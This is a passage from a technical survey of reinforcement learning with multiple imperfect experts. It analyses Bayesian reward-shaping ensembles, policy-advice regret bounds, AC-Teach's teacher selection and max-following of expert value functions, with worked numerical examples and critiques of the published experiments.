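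After the agent observes a return *d* from state *s*, the evidence e_i for expert *i* is the height of that expert's bell curve at *d*. The evidence is large if the expert's potential was close to *d*.

The agent represents its beliefs about the weights as a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one. It has one positive parameter α_i for each expert. The expected weight of expert *i* is α_i/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters, and a larger α₀ means firmer beliefs. Setting every α_i to 1 at the start makes all sets of weights equally probable.

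The agent updates these beliefs by the BMC rule, with the evidence in place of the forecast probabilities. The result is no longer a single Dirichlet distribution but a sum of several, and the sum grows with every return. The algorithm therefore replaces it with the one Dirichlet distribution that has the same expected weights and the same expected square for one of them. This is called moment matching. The new expected weights are

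m_i = α_i · (e_i + E) / (E · (α₀ + 1)), where E = Σ_j e_j · α_j,

and a similar formula gives the new α₀. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of experts. The closest Dirichlet distribution in KL divergence would match different quantities, the expected logarithms of the weights, but finding it takes a slower, repeated calculation.

Training then follows a loop:

1. Before each episode, the agent blends the potentials using the expected weights, Φ̂(s) = Σ_i α_i · Φ_i(s) / α₀.
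2. It runs the episode with the shaping term γΦ̂(s′) − Φ̂(s) added to the reward, and learns by whatever method the designer has chosen.
3. It goes through the states it visited, with the return that followed each one, and updates σ and the weights.

The last step treats each return as a separate piece of evidence, although returns from one episode overlap heavily. In a 200-step episode, one large penalty near the end lowers almost all 200 returns, and the agent counts it once for each.

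### Why the weights can miss the right blend

The paper's argument for BMC is that it converges toward the best combination of experts. A simple case, not taken from the paper, shows that the algorithm need not find that combination. The numbers come from applying the paper's formulas to invented values.

Suppose one expert's potential in some state is 0 and another's is 20, while every return from that state is 12. Let σ be 5, which is possible because σ reflects the spread of returns over all states. A weight of 0.6 on the second expert would make the blended potential equal the return, since 0.6 × 20 = 12.

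A return of 12 is closer to 20 than to 0, so the evidence for the second expert is e^1.6, or about 4.95, times as large as the evidence for the first. From a uniform prior, the first return raises the second expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.61, and the weight then keeps rising.

| Returns of 12 observed | Weight on the expert that gives 20 | Blended potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 12.2 |
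| 2 | 0.69 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 19.8 |

Moment matching is not to blame, because the exact posterior gives almost the same figures, with a weight of 0.90 after ten returns. The problem is that the algorithm learns from one kind of blend and uses another. When it learns, it blends the experts' bell curves. The probability of a return of 12 under a weight *w* on the second expert is

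(1 − w) · e₁ + w · e₂,

which rises in a straight line with *w* because e₂ is larger than e₁. The highest value is at *w* = 1. When the algorithm computes the potential, however, it blends the experts' numbers. A mixture of a bell curve around 0 and a bell curve around 20 has two humps and a valley between them, and a return of 12 falls in the valley. Nothing in the update checks whether 20*w* is close to 12.

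The update finds a blend when the returns look as if a different expert were right each time. For example, if 40% of the returns were 0 and 60% were 20, it would settle near 0.6, though the average return would still be 12. When all the returns lie between two experts' potentials, it moves toward the closer expert, much as averaging does. An update based on a normal distribution of returns around the blended potential would fit best at 0.6.

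The agent in this example can still learn the optimal policy, because a potential of 20, like any other potential, does not change which policy is optimal. But the agent loses the faster learning that a well-chosen blend was supposed to provide.

### Early returns describe a poor policy

V\* is the return under the best policy, but the evidence consists of the returns the agent obtains, which are usually much lower at the start of training.

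In a task with γ = 1 and a reward of −1 for every move, one state is 10 moves from the goal. Expert A knows V\* and gives this state −10. Expert B gives every state −50, so its potential never changes during the task and provides no guidance on the way to the goal. An untrained agent that takes 60 moves to reach the goal from this state gets a return of −60. With σ = 20, this return favours B by e³, or about 20 to 1. Once the agent has learned to take 10 moves, each return from this state favours A by about 7 to 1. But the update doesn't discount old returns, so the earlier evidence counts as much as the later evidence. The weights are therefore likely to be worst in the early episodes, when the agent needs guidance most.

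A designer could reduce this problem by discounting old returns, but this would make the weights noisier. Waiting until the agent performs well before learning the weights would also give better evidence, but by then the advice could do little to speed up learning.

### Closeness to the return is a poor measure of guidance

The evidence depends on the absolute level of an expert's potential, while shaping uses only differences in potential between states. In the same task, an expert whose potential is V\* plus 40 ranks every state correctly. It gives the same shaping rewards as V\* on every move except the last, where the potential has to drop to zero. For the state with a return of −10, however, its potential is 30. An expert that assigns −10 to every state gives no information about where the goal is, but it matches this return exactly, and the evidence favours it by about 7 to 1.

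This also limits what a designer can gain by adding a potential of zero as an extra expert. Used alone, a zero potential means no shaping, but as one of several experts it gains weight only when returns are close to zero, so it may not help the agent ignore bad advice. Suppose returns are around −50, and a misleading expert gives potentials between −60 and −40 that lead the agent away from the goal. Each return of −50 then favours the misleading expert over the zero potential by at least 20 to 1. The agent needs to know whether the advice speeds up learning, which the evidence doesn't measure.

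With γ below 1 the level does affect learning, though in a different way from the one the algorithm scores. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a designer adds the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. The ranking of states stays the same, but all rewards between non-terminal states shift by a fixed amount *b*. They recommend

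b = (1 − γ) · Q_init − r,

where Q_init is the agent's initial estimate for every action and *r* is the usual reward for a step. The aim is that a move to a better state should raise the estimate for that action above its initial value and a move to a worse state should lower it, so that the agent repeats the good move. With γ = 0.95, initial estimates of zero and a cost of 1 per step, *b* is 1, and the designer should lower the potential by 20. This depends on how the agent was set up. An expert's closeness to the observed returns does not reveal it.

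Terminal potentials must remain zero, so a large shift in the other potentials can make every way of ending an episode, including reaching the goal, look attractive, or make them all look bad.

Müller and Kudenko also showed how much the initial estimates matter even with perfect advice. They used V\* as the potential in a task where the agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid between opposite corners. Agents whose initial estimates were all 1 or all −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Those that started at zero converged fast, though their performance took longer to stabilize. An agent can therefore fail test 2 even when all the weight is on the best possible expert.

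### What the 2018 experiments tested

Gimelfarb and colleagues tried the algorithm on two small problems, each with five experts. They combined it with Q-learning and the closely related SARSA, which store their estimates in a table, and with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network. They averaged the results over 100 runs for each tabular method and 20 for the DQN. The networks were tiny by later standards, with two hidden layers of 25 units in the first problem and 12 in the second.

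The first problem was a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order. Each move cost 1 point and an invalid move cost 2. The experts were:

- the optimal value function V\*;
- a sensible estimate based on how many flags were still missing;
- a potential of zero everywhere;
- a random potential between −20 and 20;
- the negative of V\*, which reverses the best advice.

The algorithm gave most of the weight to V\* and performed almost as well as an agent that used V\* alone, with all three learning methods. The sensible estimate was about as useful as V\* to the tabular methods, but much less useful to the DQN.

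In the second problem, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step, for up to 500 steps. No exact V\* was available. One expert scored states by how close the pole was to vertical, and another was a small neural network trained beforehand. As before, the other three were zero, random and the negative of the best-informed potential, which here was the network's. Gimelfarb and colleagues write that the angle score might be better than the network because the network's estimates were biased and noisy. They also write that the learned weights were sensitive to such errors, which implies that weight shifted from the network to the angle score, but they give no figure.

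These results show that the algorithm can find a good potential among bad ones, but the grid was a favourable test. No policy can have an expected return above V\*, and V\* is never positive in this task, so a beginner's low returns are closest to V\*, then to zero, then to −V\*. The weakness described above, in which early failures support a pessimistic expert, had little chance to appear because no expert was consistently too pessimistic. A potential of −50 everywhere would have been a harder test than the reversed one.

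CartPole was less favourable in this respect. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, a pole that falls within 13 steps gives a return below 10. The angle score gives an upright pole a potential of 20, so such returns are closer to the zero expert's value of 0. The agent evidently recovered from any early error of this kind, though the experiment was not designed to isolate it.

Neither problem required combining experts, since each set included at least one potential that was good on its own. The experiments therefore support the claim that the agent can find a good expert, but they provide little evidence that it can find a good combination when no expert is good alone. Gimelfarb and colleagues also hand-picked learning settings that worked well for all the experts. A designer facing a new task would have to do this without knowing which experts are good.

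### The reviewers' objections

In their published reviews, all three NeurIPS reviewers of *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (2018) saw merit in the idea but considered the experiments limited. One asked what would happen with nine bad experts and one good one, or with no good expert.

With a uniform prior over ten experts, the one good expert starts with a weight of 0.1. If it gives V\* correctly and the other nine reverse it, the blended potential is −0.8 V\*, so the agent gets mostly reversed advice during its first episode. Under the update formulas, even if every return decisively supported the good expert, the first would raise its weight only to 2/11, or 0.18, and it would take 80 returns to reach 0.9. That is still less than one episode of 200 steps. Having many bad experts is therefore a small obstacle as long as the returns identify the good one. If the returns favour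 a bad expert for the reasons given above, the good expert may be slow to gain weight even if there are only two experts.

If no expert is good, the agent keeps its guarantee for test 1, but there is no limit on how much time it can lose. The same reviewer asked whether the method assumes that the true values lie in the convex hull of the experts' potentials, meaning that some weighted average of the potentials equals the true values. A blend that matches the true values exactly does require this, and because the algorithm uses one set of weights, the same average has to work in every state. Another reviewer raised the case of experts who are useful in different states.

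The reviewers also noted that the agent never chooses actions to find out which expert is right. It relies on whatever evidence it gathers while pursuing its task. Many Bayesian methods choose actions for this purpose, but the experiments did not compare the agent with any of them.

The reviewer objected to the lack of a convergence proof, but accepted after reading the reply that there was a theoretical guarantee because the experts supply potentials. That guarantee is policy invariance, which does not establish what values the experts' weights converge to. Gimelfarb and colleagues leave that analysis to future work, along with weights that vary by state or action and tests on large, realistic problems, where they expect imperfect advice to cause more trouble.

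The published curves are also uncertain because of a coding error. In the notes to their code, *Bayesian Reward Shaping Ensemble Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the team reports fixing "a critical error in the training loop". The program had been computing returns in the wrong order and using them to update the weights. The team also removed notebooks with outdated experiments, but does not explain in the notes whether the error affected the paper's curves or by how much. The error has no bearing on policy invariance because it concerned the evidence for the weights. It does affect how much confidence to place in the reported weights, and a replication would need the corrected code.

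### Weighting demonstrators by their goals

The same team's *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (2020) proposes a method that avoids some of these problems. The experts are demonstrators who pursued different goals, and each leaves a record of its actions and rewards. The agent has to work out which demonstrators' goals resemble its own.

A neural network learns a set of features that all the tasks share. Each task's reward is then modelled as a weighted sum of these features, so a list of numbers w_i describes the goal of demonstrator *i*, and another list describes the agent's own task. Bayesian regression gives an estimate μ_i of each list and a measure v_i of its uncertainty. The agent chooses shares a_i, which are non-negative and sum to one, to minimize

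‖μ_target − Σ_i a_i · μ_i‖² + Σ_i a_i² · v_i.

The first term compares the agent's goal with the blend of the demonstrators' goals. The second discourages heavy reliance on a demonstrator whose goal is uncertain. A standard solver quickly finds each demonstrator's share of the blend.

This rule blends numbers both when learning and when scoring the result, so it can solve the problem that the 2018 update could not. If two demonstrators' goals are 0 and 20 on a single feature and the agent's is 12, the second demonstrator's best share is 0.6 when the estimates are certain. If both estimates are equally uncertain, the share moves somewhat toward one half. The evidence also suits its purpose better because it consists of individual rewards rather than returns, so a beginner who wanders around the table can still learn what the task rewards.

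The agent then learns partly from the demonstrators' records, sampled according to the shares, and partly from its own experience, gradually reducing its use of the records to zero. The method doesn't use the potential form, so policy invariance is no longer guaranteed. The result of Test 1 therefore depends on whether the advice fades out and whether the agent can recover from anything misleading it learned earlier.

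Gimelfarb and colleagues tested the method in 20 trials on mathematical functions with ten variables, where the agent had to find the lowest point, and in 5 trials on a simulated supply chain. The supply chain had a factory and six warehouses, and the agent controlled production and shipments by setting 44 continuous quantities. The demonstrations came from three scenarios with different transport costs. When its task matched one of these scenarios, the agent did about as well as it did with the best single demonstrator.

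In a new scenario that resembled two of the old ones, the method gave those two roughly equal shares. It performed substantially better than two of the three demonstrators alone. This is more direct evidence for blending than the 2018 experiments, though it comes from one scenario and five trials. The method assumes that all tasks share the same features and differ only in what they reward. The tests did not include a case where every demonstrator was unsuited to the task.

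### Weights that depend on the state

In a 2021 paper, *Contextual Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains via Deep Mixtures-of-Experts*, the team took up the case of experts who are useful in different places. Each expert now consists of a policy and a model of the environment it was trained in, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A neural network assigns the experts a separate set of weights b_i(s) in each state. It learns by making the observed transitions as probable as possible under the blended model:

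P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i b_i(s) · P_i(s′ | s, a).

If a joint moves as expert 1's model predicts in the middle of the table but as expert 2's model predicts at the edge, the agent can give expert 1 more weight in the middle and expert 2 more weight at the edge. It can use these weights to choose which expert's policy to try, or to build a shaping potential when rewards are rare.

Transitions are available from the first step, even before the agent has succeeded at the task, so this evidence does not favour pessimistic experts early in training. But the weights measure whether an expert's model of the environment is accurate, and an expert with an accurate model can still have a bad policy. The method would give a high weight to such an expert.

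Gimelfarb and colleagues support their approach with a bound on the error in a policy's value when the model is wrong. This error is at most γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward times the error in the transition probabilities. With γ = 0.95, γ/(1 − γ)² is 380, so the bound allows a large error in the value even when the error in the model is small. The paper does not prove that the learned weights converge.

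The version for continuous, deterministic tasks also blends bell curves, one around each expert's predicted next position. If one model predicts that the joint will move to 0, another predicts 20, and it always moves to 12, the weight goes to the model that predicts 20, as in the 2018 algorithm. This does less harm when the agent uses the weights to pick one expert's policy, because it then doesn't average anything.

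Another way to avoid misleading potentials is to do without outside experts. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential. The designer doesn't have to supply a potential suited to the task, but the agent loses whatever a good expert could have told it at the start, when its own estimates are least informative.

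## Choosing which teacher to consult from observed rewards

When teachers propose actions instead of adding to the reward, the agent has to decide whose proposals to try.

### Picking one policy for the whole task

The simplest approach is to let one expert at a time control the agent and settle on whichever earns most. Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, proved a regret bound for an algorithm of this kind, RLPA. It receives *m* fixed policies and works as follows:

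1. For each policy, it adds a margin to the average reward per step seen so far. The margin shrinks as the policy runs for longer.
2. It runs the policy with the highest total until that policy's number of steps has doubled.
3. If the policy's average reward drops by more than the margins allow, it sets the policy aside.
4. It repeats this in trials of doubling length, and each new trial starts with all the policies again.

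The margin depends on the span *H* of the best policy, which measures how much total reward that policy can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one. The algorithm doesn't know *H*, so it uses a guess f(T) that grows with time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after *T* steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

24 · (f(T) + 1) · √(3 · T · m · ln(T/δ)), plus smaller terms.

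The agent is compared with the best of the *m* policies. The bound grows roughly with the square root of *T*, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero and the agent passes the weaker form of test 3 in the long run. The formula does not include the number of states or actions, which makes the method attractive for large tasks.

However, the constants are so large that with three policies, δ = 0.05 and the recommended f(T) = ln T, the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret until about 36 million steps. The theorem also applies only after e^H steps, which is 485 million if the span is 20. In the experiments, RLPA did much better than the bound guarantees. On a grid with 64 states, it had lower regret than a standard learner without advice throughout 100,000 steps. But one of its four policies was always optimal for the task, so the experiments did not test the case where every policy is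 wrong.

The theorem assumes that the best policy reaches the same long-run average reward from every state, so it must be able to recover, with a limited loss of reward, from whatever a bad policy does during its turn. This assumption fails in some tasks, although Azar and colleagues call it mild and write that it holds trivially when the optimal policy is in the set. Once a robot arm has broken a joint, for example, even the optimal policy may earn nothing, so its average reward depends on the starting state. The bound therefore doesn't help with test 4. A later section returns to harm that an agent cannot undo.

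If the best controller earns 0.6 per step where 0.9 is possible, an agent that always chooses that controller still earns 30,000 points less than the maximum over 100,000 steps, so it fails test 1. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary learner would eventually overtake RLPA in this case, and ask whether one algorithm could combine the advantages of both.

*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) describes a method that runs several learning algorithms, each with a presumed limit on its regret, and compares their average rewards. If one learner's average is clearly below another's, even after adding the shortfall its presumed limit allows, that limit must be false and the method drops the learner. A designer could include RLPA as one learner and an algorithm that ignores all experts as another. If the experts' advice were bad, the agent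 would still spend some of its experience following it before dropping RLPA.

Researchers still choose between whole policies, but now these policies often continue to learn. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) start with several policies trained on recorded data and have a limited budget for improving them in the real environment. They fit a straight line to each policy's recent scores to forecast its performance, then train the policy with the highest optimistic forecast. In simulated robotics tasks, this used the budget better than training only one policy or dividing the budget equally. A policy that starts badly can still end up the best if its forecast is good enough for it to receive training.

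An agent that selects whole policies cannot use one controller in the middle of the table and another at the edge, no matter how much experience it has.

### Choosing a teacher at every step

AC-Teach (Kurenkov et al., 2019) addresses this limit by choosing at every step among actions proposed by the teachers and by a learner that it trains.

Kurenkov and colleagues define the kinds of teacher for tasks where the only reward comes from reaching a goal and each action has a predictable result. In these tasks, the value of a state under a policy depends only on how many steps the policy needs to reach the goal from that state.

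- A teacher is partial if, in some part of the state space but not all of it, its action leads to a state from which an optimal policy would reach the goal sooner.
- A set of teachers is insufficient, as noted earlier, if no choice among their actions reaches the goal. A set counts as sufficient if it can reach the goal from just one possible starting state, which is a low bar.
- Teacher B contradicts teacher A if, in some state, following B for one step leaves A with further to go. The controllers that steer around different sides of a cup contradict each other in this sense, although each is fine alone.

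Frequent switching hurts performance when teachers contradict each other. An agent that alternates between two such teachers may hover in front of the cup, and the poor results may lead it to rate both as useless.

AC-Teach compares proposals using a single critic that estimates an action's value regardless of its source. Adding a teacher therefore adds a proposal to score without adding a model to learn. The critic is a neural network with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Dropout was introduced to improve training, and *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) proposed leaving it on afterwards and treating the variation in the network's outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Each random selection of units then serves as one draw from the agent's beliefs, which is what Thompson sampling needs.

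At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It collects one proposed action from the learner and one from each teacher.
2. It draws one version of the critic and finds the proposal with the highest value under that version.
3. It estimates the probability that this proposal is better than the one from the policy currently in control.
4. It switches if the probability is at least 0.6 × 0.99^*n*, where *n* is the number of steps since the last switch. Otherwise the current policy keeps control.

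The last step is the commitment rule. Its threshold starts at 0.6 and falls below 0.5 after 19 steps, so the agent tends to stay with a policy for a while but cannot get stuck with it.

To estimate the probability, the agent samples the critic 50 times for each of the two actions, fits a normal distribution to each set of samples and adds a fixed 0.1 to each variance. The added variance makes switching harder, because even if all 50 samples for each action agree, the two values must differ by about 0.11 for the probability to reach 0.6. In a task with a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum return of 4, an action that saves two steps is worth less than 0.08, so the agent would have to wait about five steps before switching for that reason. Performance was most sensitive to the dropout precision, the parameter that sets the added variance.

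The remaining component concerns how the critic learns. In the method that AC-Teach builds on, the critic's estimate for an action moves toward

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the learner would take in the next state. Early in training, much of the experience comes from teachers, so the critic has little evidence about the learner's actions and may overestimate them. These errors then spread to earlier states through the formula. AC-Teach instead lets a′ be the action that its whole selection procedure would choose. This is the behavioural target, and it keeps the critic closer to actions that the agent really tries. The drawback is that the estimates now assume the teachers will still be available at the next step, even though the learner will eventually have to act alone.

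### What the 2019 experiments found

Kurenkov and colleagues tested AC-Teach on three simulated tasks, adding random noise to the teachers' actions in most of the experiments:

| Task | What the agent must do | Partial teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Path Following | Visit the four corners of a square in a random order | One for each corner |
| Pick and Place | Grasp a cube with a robot arm and move it to a target | One that picks, one that places |
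| Hook Sweep | Use a hook to move a cube that is out of reach | One that grasps the hook, one that positions it, two that sweep in opposite directions |

The paper compares its method with a learner without teachers, a critic without dropout, random selection among the policies, and a separate network trained to select one. It reports each result over five runs and shows the returns only as curves, so it is hard to say how large or certain the differences were.

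In Pick and Place, AC-Teach learned faster and reached higher returns than every alternative. With the two partial teachers, it outperformed a hand-written controller that combined them without noise. When the only teacher was a noisy one for picking, only AC-Teach learned the task, and it nearly matched the noisy version of the full controller. Because that teacher covered only picking, the learner must have discovered how to place the cube by itself.

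Adding one, two or four teachers that proposed random actions made AC-Teach progressively worse in Pick and Place, though it still outperformed the alternatives. In Path Following, random teachers did not reduce its performance. AC-Teach also learned to ignore a Path Following teacher that always moved away from the current goal, but the other teacher in that test could complete the whole task. An agent with one competent teacher can learn what good results look like, which makes a harmful one easier to detect.

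In tests that removed parts of the method, commitment helped only in the two robot tasks, and the behavioural target helped only in Path Following. Kurenkov and colleagues suggest that the critic gets less varied data in Path Following because the task has little randomness, and that in Pick and Place the arm can push the cube away if it changes teachers at the wrong time. A designer with a new task would not know beforehand which component matters.

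The teachers are available only during training. Kurenkov and colleagues wanted them to guide exploration so that the learner ends up with a policy that needs no outside help. This mainly helps with test 1, because the final policy doesn't have to combine the teachers' actions and can in principle be optimal. A teacher whose advice becomes outdated after training also can't mislead the deployed agent.

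Removing the teachers after training does not ensure that the learner passes test 3. In Path Following, the alternative with a separate selection network performed much better with its teachers' help during training than its learner did alone afterwards. AC-Teach showed the opposite pattern, but no theorem guarantees this. Removing the teachers afterwards also gives no protection during training, when the agent actually carries out their actions.

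### When the critic is confidently wrong

AC-Teach judges teachers only by its critic's estimates, so its reliability depends on whether the agent corrects the critic's errors. Suppose teacher A proposes an action whose true value is 2, but the critic estimates 8. The agent will try the action, observe poor results and correct the estimate. The error is temporary, though it wastes some experience and could damage a table if the action presses too hard.

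The reverse error, underestimating an action, can last much longer. Suppose teacher A's action is worth 8 but the critic estimates 2, while teacher B's action is worth 5 and estimated correctly. The agent follows B and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake, unless what it learns elsewhere happens to raise the estimate for A. Thompson sampling solves this only if the critic is uncertain enough about A that some of its draws for A exceed those for B, so that the agent tries A's action.

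Dropout need not produce that variation. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the case of a simple linear network with *d* units, each of which stays on with probability *p*. The standard deviation of its answers is

estimate × √((1 − p) / (d · p)).

This formula does not include the number of observations. With 64 units and *p* = 0.8, the values that Kurenkov and colleagues used for each hidden layer in Path Following, the standard deviation is always 6.25% of the estimate. Their critic was not linear, so this calculation only illustrates how badly the measure can behave. The estimate of 2 for teacher A would have a standard deviation of 0.125, and the estimate of 5 for teacher B about 0.31. If the two vary independently, A would win a draw only if the difference between them fell about nine standard deviations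 from its mean. In practice, the agent would never try A, because the critic wrongly gave it a low estimate and the formula therefore gave it a small standard deviation too.

The same formula can leave too much uncertainty when the agent has plenty of data. If two actions earn 0.50 and 0.55 on average and the agent's estimates are exact, the draws still favour the worse action about 14% of the time, however long the agent has been learning. Osband and colleagues proved that regret grows in proportion to time under Thompson sampling with dropout in this kind of network, but only logarithmically with a suitable posterior. They also proved that, for any network with a fixed dropout rate, training on many copies of the same data gives the same spread of answers as training on one copy.

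Tests on larger problems gave similar results. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared an agent's uncertainty in its training environment with its uncertainty in a mirrored version it had not seen. Neither dropout method consistently gave higher uncertainty in the mirrored version, and at times during training uncertainty was higher in the familiar one. Networks trained on different random samples of the data did better. But *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that both dropout and ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, were poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Replacing one dropout critic with several critics may therefore not solve the problem.

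A better founded option is to let the dropout rate fall as data accumulate, as *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does. This addresses the excess uncertainty late in training, but Osband and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees how quickly the uncertainty will become accurate. They propose adding a different random function to each network in an ensemble and leaving that function unchanged during training. Training brings the networks' predictions together where there are data, and the random functions keep them different elsewhere. In tasks that required a long series of correct moves to reach a reward, this method handled much longer series than dropout did.

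AC-Teach outperformed the version without dropout, so the random draws evidently helped. This does not show that they measured uncertainty correctly, because random variation can also help an agent explore. The section on degraded experts compares Thompson sampling with scoring actions pessimistically. Pessimistic scoring relies on the same uncertainty estimates and would not help the agent choose a teacher whose value the critic underestimates.

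### Do agents prefer cautious teachers?

An agent can also choose a teacher without a critic, by recording how much reward each teacher has brought. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) report that agents using such a rule surprisingly favored the teacher with the smallest reward for reaching the goal, choosing it 93.16% of the time in 1,250 runs. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to a preference for consistent guidance and suggest that it could make robots safer.

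The task was to reach one corner of a 10-by-10 grid. Five teachers had learned to reach the same corner, each with its own reward for reaching the goal and penalty for every other step. The third column gives the total reward under each scheme for a direct route of 18 moves from the opposite corner.

| Teacher | Goal reward and step penalty | Total for the direct route | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
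| T0, high reward | +100, −0.1 | 98.30 | 1.49% |
| T1, low penalty | +10, −0.01 | 9.83 | T1 to T3 together: 5.35% |
| T2, balanced | +10, −0.1 | 8.30 | |
| T3, high penalty | +10, −1.0 | −7.00 | |
| T4, conservative | +5, −0.05 | 4.15 | 93.16% |

The student always consulted the teacher with the highest sum of past rewards. Because this rule uses a sum and not an average, the student can keep choosing a teacher that succeeded early, even if another earns more per episode. A teacher that brought 4 points in each of 100 episodes has a total of 400. Another that brought 9 points in its only episode has a total of 9, so the student never returns to it. RLPA avoids this by comparing averages and giving a larger margin to policies it has tried less.

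This explains why the student would stay with one teacher, but not why that teacher was usually T4. Mesto and Cruz argue that smaller step penalties keep a teacher's total higher during the early failures. By that argument, the student should usually choose T1, because its step penalty is a fifth of T4's and its goal reward is twice as large.

Consistency isn't a convincing explanation either. Mesto and Cruz describe T4 as a low-variance teacher but report no variance for any of the five teachers. T4's goal reward and step penalty are half of T2's. Halving every reward does not change which actions are best, so "conservative" and "balanced" teachers with the same training would give the same advice. In this grid, all five reward schemes make the shortest route the best one. If the student's totals count its own rewards instead of the teachers', the schemes should matter even less.

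Each teacher also started its training from a different square and explored at a different rate, between 0.1 and 0.3. If Mesto and Cruz list these settings in the order of the teachers, T4 explored the most and may have learned good moves for more of the grid. The selection rule is the most likely reason that one teacher was chosen so often, and differences in training plausibly explain why that teacher was T4. Training all five teachers under identical conditions, or exchanging their starting squares and exploration rates, would help to test these explanations.

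The study also reports that teachers need an availability and an accuracy of at least 0.6 each. Availability is the probability that the teacher gives advice at a given step, and accuracy is the probability that the advice is right. These thresholds come from a separate experiment in which the goal moved every ten episodes and the student automatically consulted the specialist for the current goal, so they do not show how well a student can choose a teacher from rewards.

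| Availability and accuracy | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No teachers | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Mesto and Cruz tested only multiples of 0.2, so the thresholds could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The threshold for accuracy may reflect how they defined wrong advice. A teacher that was wrong gave the worst action it knew, and the student followed any advice it received. If a right action moves one square closer to the goal and a wrong one moves one square away, a student that always receives advice with accuracy ω gains 2ω − 1 squares per step on average, so it makes progress only if ω is above 0.5. If wrong advice were random instead, the student could still make progress at an accuracy of 0.4. The best result in the table came from constant, accurate advice, which left the student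 with hardly any choices to make beyond carrying out the specialist's actions.

Mesto and Cruz acknowledge that their findings come only from small grids and need testing in continuous control and on real robots. The grid also had no dangerous route for a cautious teacher to avoid, so the experiment could not show whether the rule leads agents to safer teachers. The effect of ranking teachers by total reward without exploring should carry over to other tasks, because one teacher's early lead can keep a better teacher from being consulted enough to show that it is better.

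## Following the expert with the highest estimated value in each state

AC-Teach has no theorem that limits how badly its agent can do. Cheng and colleagues looked for a way to combine flawed experts that would come with such a theorem. They start from the earlier point that one bad expert can spoil a fixed mixture. Suppose a mixture picks one of the arm's three controllers at random at each step, and the bad controller has a 3% chance of overloading a joint in each step it controls. The arm then has a 1% chance of damage per step, or about 63% over 100 steps. Cheng and colleagues instead compare, in each state, the reward every expert would earn from there onward.

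### Max-following and max-aggregation

Episodes in this setting have a fixed length, rewards lie between 0 and 1 without discounting, and the state includes the time. As before, V^k(s) is the value of expert *k* in state *s*, and the highest of these values is

f(s) = max_k V^k(s).

A max-following agent takes the action of the expert with the highest V^k(s), and chooses again at the next step. A max-aggregation agent looks one step ahead and takes the action *a* with the highest

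r(s,a) + E[f(s′)],

which may be an action that no expert proposes.

If one expert is the best in every state, max-following copies it, while max-aggregation improves on it wherever a different next move would lead to a higher reward. But neither method is always better. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the expert with the highest value at the start goes left, and max-following goes on to earn the optimal reward. Max-aggregation compares the best expert values after each move, finds 0.7 on the left and 0.75 on the right, and goes right for a final reward of 0.75. Its estimate for the left is too low because it assumes that a single expert will make all the remaining moves. With other rewards, max-aggregation does better.

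### Why max-following is at least as good as every expert

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which relies on the same cancellation as the proof for reward shaping. Define the advantage of an action over f as

A(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[f(s′)] − f(s),

and set f to zero at the end of the episode. Adding up the advantages along an episode cancels the intermediate values of f, so for any policy π

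V^π(s₀) − f(s₀) = E[Σ_t A(s_t, a_t)].

If the policy's expected advantage is at least zero in every state, then V^π(s) ≥ f(s) in every state.

Max-following meets this condition. Suppose expert 1 has the highest value in state *s*. Then f(s) = V^1(s), and the agent takes expert 1's action. In the next state f is at least V^1, since it is the highest of all the experts' values, so

A(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) + E[V^1(s′)] − V^1(s) = 0.

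The last step follows from the definition of V^1. Max-aggregation takes the action with the largest advantage, so its advantage is at least zero too.

With exact values, both methods therefore pass the stronger form of test 3, though they can still fail test 1.

The guarantee can also be trivial even when the experts could do the task well together. Suppose one controller can only lift a cube and another can only place a cube that the arm already holds, as in one of the AC-Teach tasks, and the only reward is for placing it. At the start, neither controller can earn the reward alone, so both have a value of zero. Max-following therefore doesn't favor the lifting controller, and the theorem guarantees only a return of at least zero.

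### Two equally poor experts that become optimal by switching

In Cheng and colleagues' switching example, one expert always goes left and the other always goes right, and each earns a reward of 1/2. An agent that switches between them once can earn 3/4, and one that switches twice can earn 1, the highest possible reward.

Three moves are enough to reproduce these figures. Let left-left-left and right-right-right each pay 1/2, left-right-right 3/4, left-right-left 1, and every other sequence nothing.

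| Moves so far | Value of the left expert | Value of the right expert | Max-following move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either (tie) |
| Left | 1/2 | 3/4 | Right |
| Left, right | 1 | 3/4 | Left |

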